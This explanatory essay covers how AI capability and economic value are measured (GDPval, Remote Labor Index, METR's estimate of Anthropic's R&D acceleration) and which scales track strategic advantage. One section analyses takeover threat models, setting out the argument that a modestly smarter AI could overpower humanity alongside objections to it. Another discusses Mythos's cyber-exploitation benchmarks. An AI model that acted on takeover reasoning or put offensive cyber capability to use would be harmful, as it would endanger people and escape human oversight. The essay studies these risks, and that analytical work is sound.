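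### Judged against a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, measures the match rate on office work in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, along with the document, spreadsheet or other file they had produced. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and two unlabeled files, one from a person and one from an AI model, and chose the better file or called a tie. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the AI wins or ties. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

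On this scale, a model as good as a professional would score far below 100%. If two equally good accountants competed and the graders called a tie in a tenth of cases, each would win or tie 55% of the time. A score of 83% is therefore well above parity on these tasks. It doesn't mean AI can do 83% of an accountant's job, because the task-writers supplied complete instructions and all the files, while at work someone first has to find out what the client wants. The score also counts every loss the same, whether the report was slightly clumsy or disastrous.

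*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar comparison to whole freelance projects. It collects 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $630. The AI agent receives the same brief and files the freelancer had. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the score is the percentage of projects that pass.

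In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent completed more than 16 times as many projects as a year earlier, while failures fell by about 40%, from 97.5 to 58.7 per hundred projects.

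In the autumn of 2025, leading models scored close to 50% on GDPval and under 3% on the Remote Labor Index, although both were meant to test economically valuable work. Much of the difference comes from the choice of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, whereas many of the freelance projects needed three-dimensional models, video or technical drawings. A percentage on either test applies only to the jobs in that test. The 41.3% also lacks a proper human baseline. The original freelancer scores 100% by definition, because their file is the standard, but a second freelancer with the same brief would probably fall short on some projects.

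### What a finished task costs

A match rate doesn't show whether using the AI saves time or money. On GDPval, the professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and GPT-5 took about four and a half. The professionals took 90 times as long and cost 474 times as much as the model's fees. But at least half of the model's files were worse than the professional's, and finding out which ones required a review that took an expert 109 minutes per file on average.

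Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. With success rate p,

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − p) × human time

GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in 38.8% of comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.612 × 404, or about 361 minutes. The professional works 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it, whereas the raw ratio is 90. Trying the model saves time only if its success rate is above 113.5/404, or 28%. At a success rate of 83% and the same review time, the speed-up would be 2.2. It would be only 3.6 even if the model never failed, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking.

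The same formula works in dollars, and cost per finished task is probably the most useful number for an employer. The formula can understate that cost because it assumes reviewers catch every bad file, and the ones they miss create costs later. It can also overstate the cost because it assumes people redo a flawed draft from scratch, when repairing it is often faster.

Some benchmarks measure performance in money. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,400 real programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. A model "earns" the price of each job it completes. This scale looks ideal because dollars have a true zero and the market, rather than the test designer, sets the weights.

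However, the price of a job did not predict whether AI would succeed at it. Prices on SWE-Lancer ranged from $50 to $32,000 and reflected what it took to get someone to do the work. In one case, the client raised its offer from $1,000 to $8,000 over four weeks before anyone solved the problem. A job may be expensive because it is urgent or because few freelancers know that part of the code, and neither necessarily makes it hard for a model. Earnings on SWE-Lancer measure the market value of the finished work but are a poor measure of ability, particularly since one $32,000 job counts as much as 640 jobs at $50.

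### Work AI could do and work it does

Economists use exposure scores to estimate the share of work that AI could do. In the best-known version, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged this from written descriptions, and nobody did the tasks with or without AI. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% had at least half. If AI exactly halved the time for exposed tasks and all tasks were equally long, someone whose job is 50% exposed would work only 1.33 times as fast.

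Measures of actual use have a different problem, because their percentages are shares of AI use rather than of all work. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymized conversations, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded, to describe how people use Claude. If a third of the conversations were about programming, AI could be doing a tenth of the world's programming or half of it.

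Shares of code have a clearer denominator. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarizes a study in which Simone Daniotti and colleagues analyzed more than 30 million code contributions. The researchers found that programmers in the United States wrote about a third of their new functions with AI support by the end of 2024, but estimated that programmers' output had risen by only about 4%.

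The share is far higher at AI companies. Headlines about *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of its own research, differed on the figure. The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's gave more than 90%. Anthropic later said in an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, that Claude accounted for over 90% of its code contributions in September. It also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

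Those two numbers are consistent only if Claude's share is well above 90%. If it were 90%, engineers would be writing a tenth of the new total by hand, which is 4.5 times their 2024 output and hard to believe. If they still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. Like a score on a saturated benchmark, the percentage has little room left to rise, while the amount of code can keep multiplying.

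In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It is compatible with the 90% figure because writing code and deciding what to write are different jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

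Google DeepMind used another measure. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of its production code in October, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% can't be validly compared with Anthropic's 26% or 90%. A change counts toward the 88% even if a person gave one instruction and AI wrote every line. Google also reported no significant speed-up in its progress, though Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, told an interviewer a month later that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

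### Amdahl's law

A simple formula connects the time AI saves on one part of a project with the speed of the whole. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let the project take 1 unit of time before AI, let f be the fraction that goes to coding, and let AI make the coding s times as fast. Coding now takes f/s, everything else still takes 1 − f, and so

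speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI removes 90% of that, coding becomes ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, so it goes 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast.

| Coding's share of the time | AI removes 90% of it | AI removes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37× | 1.43× |
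| 50% | 1.82× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.57× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |

A company can't tell which row of the table applies to it from the share of its code that AI writes. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code, but instructing it and checking the results takes half as long as writing that code used to. AI then removes 45% of the coding time, and the project in which coding took 30% of the time goes only 1.16 times as fast.

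The law also assumes that people keep doing the same project. It underestimates the gain when faster coding makes new work worthwhile. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an interview in which a researcher at Anthropic said that turning one idea into a working experiment could take up to two days of programming, so some experiments never happened, and that researchers now try far more ideas. The law overestimates the gain when colleagues have to spend longer reviewing the extra code.

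### From lines of code to released software

The best evidence on how much of a gain reaches the end of a project comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that was already using AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a programmer's supervision, and agents that work alone.

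| Stage | Output with AI ÷ output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same tools in the same hands therefore raised output 17-fold or by 30%, depending on where one counts.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links: each stage needs human effort as well as material from the stage before, and more of one can't easily replace the other. Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the two must go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and grows as they become interchangeable. The data fit a value of 0.25. If people's effort at the next stage stays the same and the supply of code becomes unlimited, output at that stage rises by at most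 a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises for each 1% of extra code. With σ = 0.25 the exponent is −1/3, so if θ is 0.5, infinite code gives 1.26 times the output. This is a harsher limit than Amdahl's because nobody moves the hours they saved on coding to the next stage. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would.

The true gain could be larger or smaller than 30%. Releases vary in size, and one with twice as many improvements still counts once. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and may have done so just before a busy period, although the researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no similar effect for programming tools without AI. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use. Its evidence from app stores suggests that the gain shrinks further after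 release. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of four marketplaces. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

Kwa (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, from the amount of code to the value of the research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers would have no use for more than twice the old amount of code. Kwa infers from the eightfold increase that they are less tightly linked. In a common economic model, Cobb–Douglas, in which σ is 1, the result is

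researcher's speed-up = (increase in code)^(coding's share of time) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Varying σ from 0.5 to 2 barely changes this, but only because the figure happens to be 8. The later figure of 45 times may rest on a different count, but with it the same equations give a speed-up of 6.7 with σ at 1 and only 3.7 with σ at 0.5.

Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with parts of the argument. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. Many people now generate charts and tools they would never have bothered to write, and AI may use more lines for the same task. If it uses 1.8 times as many, the speed-up drops to about 2. The elasticity of 0.25 from GitHub, which is lower than Kwa thinks possible at Anthropic, also suggests that much new code produces nothing useful. For software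 in general, I'm inclined to trust the measured releases over the inferred value, but an AI researcher's code can be useful in a single experiment even if no one releases it.

Faster researchers also don't speed up a laboratory's progress by the same factor, because their experiments need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research and development = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in research compute)^0.45

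If researchers work 2.8 times as fast and compute stays the same, the overall pace increases by a factor of about 1.8. To double it, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Asking people how much faster they work is easier than modeling it, but the answers are unreliable. In METR's trial with open-source programmers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools and habits have changed since then. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That month, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and gave the company's staff survey little weight, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

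METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of an AI company's speed-up so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the design. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

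Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models contributed to that result, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old pace.

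Readers can't check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion may well be better supported than the public evidence shows, but outsiders can't verify that.

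The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may simply have had a slow period before October 2025. If its index rose by 10 points a year then and rises by 20 now, its pace has doubled, but the current pace is only 1.4 times an industry pace of 14.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to below 50%.

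Greenblatt's formula shows why the share is so hard to settle. If labor and research compute both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%. But with only the extra labor, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast, and with only the extra compute, about 1.9 times. When factors multiply, each one's share of the result depends on the accounting rule. And if the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole speed-up.

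The individual speed-up behind a doubled pace must be larger than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms supplied 60% of the old pace and training runs are still growing at the same rate, algorithms must now improve (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or 2.7, times as fast to double the total. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, and compute doesn't increase, researchers' labor must speed up by the square of that, about 7 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find, but stresses how uncertain it is.

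Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figures of 12 times for a person and twice for the company don't contradict each other, but quoting the first as if it were the second would be misleading.

### A threshold at "twice as fast"

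Whether the pace has doubled also matters for company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company will manage risks from its models. According to Cotra, the July version has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

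In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, no measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so deciding whether Anthropic has met the threshold requires judgment.

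The factor of 2 also requires an index with equal intervals, as does any claim that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has accelerated. Suppose an index rises by 15 points in 18 months and by 20 points in the next 12, so its pace doubles from 10 points a year to 20. If each of the last 20 points represents 0.6 times as much capability as each of the first 15, the pace of capability growth has risen by a factor of 1.2. If each represents 1.4 times as much, the factor is 2.8.

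METR's own checks show that the problem matters in practice. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty was assumed to be distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score.

A speed-up factor in the strict sense avoids this difficulty because it compares two times for the same stretch of progress, just as the 1.37 in the coding example compares two ways of doing one project. If a laboratory needs 12 months to get from one model to a better one, and would have needed 24 without AI, AI has doubled its pace, however anyone rescales the distance between the two models. But nobody can observe the 24 months, so METR had to use an earlier stretch of progress instead. For small tasks, researchers can observe both times by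 choosing at random which tasks people do without AI. METR did this in 2025, but when it tried again, it found that developers were too reluctant to give up their AI tools for such a trial to work.

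## Which scales track strategic advantage

A strategic advantage is a difference in capability that changes who wins a contest or who can do something that others cannot. The value of working twice as fast as a rival therefore depends on what a laboratory gains by finishing first. If two laboratories are developing the same product and both can sell it, the slower one loses a few months of sales. It may get nothing if the first to file gets a patent.

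In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, as one large enough to give its holder complete control of the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the situation, since a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Smaller advantages also depend on the situation. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, helped by steel, horses and a recent civil war among the Incas. The same force would have no chance against a modern police force.

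### Where an advantage comes from

In a contest such as an auction or a lawsuit, all that matters is being better than the opponent, so excellent work earns nothing if the other side's is slightly better.

An advantage can also come from crossing a threshold that nobody else has crossed. Katja Grace gives an example in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve a 10, even by working together. The first AI to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best person, but it could do something that all of humanity cannot.

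Doing the same work faster, more cheaply or with more copies of a model is an advantage even when no single piece of work is better. If one copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain proof in a day, 1,000 copies working independently have a 63% chance of finding it. More copies do not help if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces. They also help less than the 63% figure implies if they make the same mistakes, and METR's repeated runs suggest they often do.

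Finally, a side may gain by failing less often, especially if one failure is enough to lose. A bank that stops 99% of attempted frauds has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 in a row. If it stops 99.9%, the chance is about 74%.

### What "10% better" is worth

Economists often model contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If the two sides have strengths a and b, then

chance that A wins = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

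The higher the exponent r, the less luck matters. When r is 0, the contest is a coin toss. When r is 1, it works like a raffle in which a and b are the numbers of tickets, so someone with 110 tickets beats someone with 100 about 52% of the time. A 100-meter race has a very high r, because a sprinter who is 10% faster almost never loses.

| r | A is 1% better | A is 10% better | A is twice as good |
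|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52% | 67% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 62% | 99% | almost 100% |

Being 10% better can therefore be worth almost nothing or make victory nearly certain. We can't tell which until someone specifies the contest.

The rules of a contest affect r. If a side wins each independent round 52.4% of the time, it wins a best-of-101 match about 68% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match about 93% of the time. A company with a small lead over its rival may win much more reliably when they compete for thousands of customers than when they compete for a single large contract.

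The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with aʳ as the strength, so researchers can estimate only aʳ from results, not a and r separately. If A is 10% better than its opponent and r is 10, A wins 72% of the time. Squaring the capability scale makes A 21% better and reduces r to 5, but A's win rate stays the same. To separate a and r, researchers need an independent ratio scale, such as speed for running. General AI capability has no such scale.

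### From small differences to large power

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that even a modest lead in intelligence could bring enormous power. One can set out the argument in six steps:

1. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet people decide what happens to chimpanzees.
2. Small differences between brains can therefore produce very large differences in what their owners can do.
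3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. The scale in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* continues far beyond Einstein.
4. An AI that passes the human level can help build a better one, which can help build a better one still, so the lead will grow.
5. Greater intelligence brings other kinds of power, because it helps with inventing technology, hacking, making money, persuading people and planning.
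6. An AI somewhat more intelligent than people could therefore soon overpower humanity.

The claim that the lead will grow depends on how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improved abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points, and each later one adds k times as many as the one before. With k = 0.5 the total gain approaches 20 points, and with k = 0.9 it approaches 100. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

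But the value of k depends on the scale, because gains that stay constant in log-odds keep growing in odds and eventually shrink in percentage points. To decide whether progress is explosive, one also needs to know how long each round takes and what the AI can do after each one.

The comparison with chimpanzees is also ambiguous. *New report*, Yudkowsky's outline of the 2013 paper, includes the question of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from greater individual intelligence and how much from a one-time change in the human line, the ability to accumulate knowledge. If most of the gap comes from accumulated knowledge, it is poor evidence that small improvements in a brain have large effects.

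### How far intelligence brings power

Grace thinks that accumulated knowledge and cooperation matter more than individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

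The contest function works the same way when a and b stand for each side's total strength. If ten rivals can combine their efforts, someone 10% better than each of them has a strength of 1.1 against their 10. That person wins about 10% of the time when r is 1, and about one time in four billion when r is 10. A contest with little luck favors the stronger side, which may not be the side with the best individual.

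Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs money, allies and trust. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But earnings are a loose measure of power, and the people compared share an economy and use much the same tools. One could object that people are too similar for us to learn much from such comparisons. Grace replies that human chess players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, while guesses at the gap between amateur and random play range from 400 to 2,800. This is good evidence that people differ widely at chess, but it doesn't show how much someone could gain by going beyond the human range.

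The gain may be small where people are already close to the best possible result. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and even a brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as useful. The human level also rises as people get better tools. Grace notes that a 2022 AI art system would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an AI image generator.

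Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, explains why small differences in skill can still matter on complex projects. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. A 10% improvement at each of ten stages multiplies the result by 2.6, just as an r of 10 multiplies the odds of winning. But one faster worker can't speed up an assembly line, and AI researchers must wait for experiments to run. The essay therefore says superintelligent AI might speed up AI research by a factor of three or a factor of a thousand.

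In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept that an AI slightly better than one person might not be able to take over, but reply that developers will keep building more capable systems until some can. This is a good answer to the comparison with a single genius, and Grace thinks AI will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. However, the capability needed for a takeover also rises as people improve their defenses. Pizarro's force, for example, would no longer be enough. Whether AI reaches that level depends on how fast the two sides improve and whether defenders can trust their own AI, and no score for a single model measures either.

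### Does strategy reward intelligence?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in engineering and much of science but doubt that it will gain much from long-range strategy. Predictions get less accurate further into the future, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A supercomputer improves the forecast for tomorrow's weather but can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Barak and Edelman argue that running a company or a country is similar because results take years and depend on many unpredictable people.

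Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They say that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

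Business leaders' average score is weak evidence of how useful more intelligence would be, because companies choose leaders for many qualities at once. In the same data, scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group of companies to 0.85 in the largest.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a deeper objection in the comments on the forum version of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Chaos erases early differences in systems that stay within fixed limits, as the weather does, but wealth and technology have kept growing. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year and the other by 10%. After 20 years, the first will be 5.7 times as large as the second, though neither had to predict what the world would be like by then. An AI could gain a large long-term advantage by making slightly better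 decisions every month. Barak replied that simple rules capture most of what anyone can predict about the long run, and that complicated ones are more sensitive to noise. This may be true of forecasting, but it doesn't address repeated small gains.

Barak and Edelman's other argument is stronger. People will have AI too, so the right comparison is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI. If the AI engineers supply most of the advantage, the two companies may be evenly matched. In the contest function, doubling both a and b leaves the odds unchanged. Barak expects something similar in hacking, where attackers and defenders will both have powerful tools.

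Kosoy doubts that people can get the full benefit of such tools, because many goals are hard to specify. Checking that precautions against a biological attack would work is much harder than checking whether a program passes a test. Another commenter suggested that AI with long-term goals might be only slightly stronger, with an advantage equivalent to 50% more computing power, but that almost everyone would still adopt it because they would have little choice in a market where small leads reliably win.

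A similar dispute continues about science. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new life forms from DNA in less than a week. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* replies that the book's own chapters on AI training suggest otherwise, since they argue that AI models are too complex for their makers to control predictably. Biology is also complex, so a superintelligence may still have to wait for experiments.

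### How large a lead did Mythos have?

Cybersecurity is a useful test case because it has every source of advantage in one field. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by May many security specialists had a more measured view. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question.

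Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treats finding a flaw as a separate skill from developing an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of a known flaw. An attacker needs both skills, but different tests measure them.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Seven months ahead means that Mythos Preview reached in April a score that the trend would have reached in November, not that rivals were seven months behind. Both models came out in April, so the gap between them was roughly four months of progress at the trend's rate, though the intervals are wide enough that it could be much smaller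 or larger.

Newer, harder tests separated the models. Some observers had seen almost no gap, but several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and many of their tests were close to saturation. On ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, only about 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws allow the required result, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, which turns a raw score of 13% into 20%. The conclusion held for any assumed maximum of 50% or more.

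The tests also differ in how many attempts they allow. Some count only one attempt, while others count a success if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt scores 10% on a one-attempt test but about 81% on a test that allows 16 independent attempts. The one-attempt score is more useful to someone with a single chance, and the 16-attempt score to someone who can run many copies of the model and check the results. Epoch's index can combine such tests, but the combined score no longer shows which kind of advantage a model has.

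The clearest threshold appears in a result that the index leaves out. Mythos Preview completed all of Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch couldn't include this result because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed. Even that average would have given much of the credit to models that got close but never finished.

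A model can stay on trend and still cross an important threshold. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought it was roughly on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its cybersecurity abilities had crossed a threshold and become frightening. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations...*, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity capabilities from eight months to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster pace.

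There was no comparable public test for finding flaws that models hadn't saturated, so Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April (142% above it) and 3.6 times that level in May (262% above it). But organizations were also spending far more on the search, helped by up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. If they had spent 3.6 times as much on an older model, they might have found just as many flaws.

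The software library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good, but a program with few flaws left is a poor test for telling a good tool from an excellent one.

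Epoch thinks the practical gain may come mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws are serious. If people need an hour to check each report, finding 100 real flaws takes 500 hours when a fifth of the reports are right, but 125 hours when four-fifths are. A count of flaws found would not show this improvement. The improvement could matter a great deal, because the results described in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) still depended on people to direct the models and check their findings.

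An advantage from crossing a threshold lasts only until others cross it or the opponent adapts. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that better open-weight models were already making the Mythos debate less important. Knowing that the lag is several months is more useful to defenders than knowing the lead in index points, because they can use the lag to estimate how long they have to repair their software.

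### Which scale for which advantage?

The ratings below are judgments based on how each scale works.

| Scale | Winning contests | Crossing thresholds | Speed, cost and copies | Failing less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark percentages | Weak: no opponent, and saturation hides leads | Good if the test includes the critical task | Weak: scores usually omit time and money | Good with many trials and a reliable answer key |
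| Percentiles and IQ | Weak: they show rank among people, not odds | Poor: they run out at the best person | Poor: they rate one test-taker | Poor: rank does not give an error rate |
| Elo ratings | Best, for the same game and opponents | Poor: a narrow win and a new ability can look alike | Weak, unless the rules limit time or money | Fair where mistakes lose games |
| Capability indexes | Fair for order, but they give no odds of winning | Weak: they average over critical abilities | Poor: they omit the cost of using a model | Weak: scores near 100% carry little information |
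| Time horizons | Weak: no opponent | Fair: they show longer tasks coming within reach | Poor: the hours are human hours | Fair at 80%, but nobody can measure 99% |
| Compute-equivalents and lags | Fair: a lag suggests how long a lead may last | Good for timing, once someone has crossed | Good for training costs, weak for running costs | Poor: they inherit the errors of the test behind them |
| Measures of paid work | Fair where clients choose the better offer | Fair: they show which jobs AI can finish | Best for cost, if they include checking | Fair: they count failures but not the damage |
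| Speed-up factors | Good for races, weak otherwise | Poor: the work stays the same | Best for speed | Fair if they include time spent on repairs |

The evidence is strongest for games, where researchers can run thousands of matches and estimate how reliably a given lead wins. It is also good for failure rates when the same event happens millions of times, as in driving. For thresholds, the evidence is often only a few successes. On Cooling Tower, one model succeeded in three of ten attempts and another in none. If both models had a 15% chance of success on each attempt, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about a tenth of the time.

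Several other models also failed every attempt, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but ten attempts are too few to show that a model can't do something. A model with a 15% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time.

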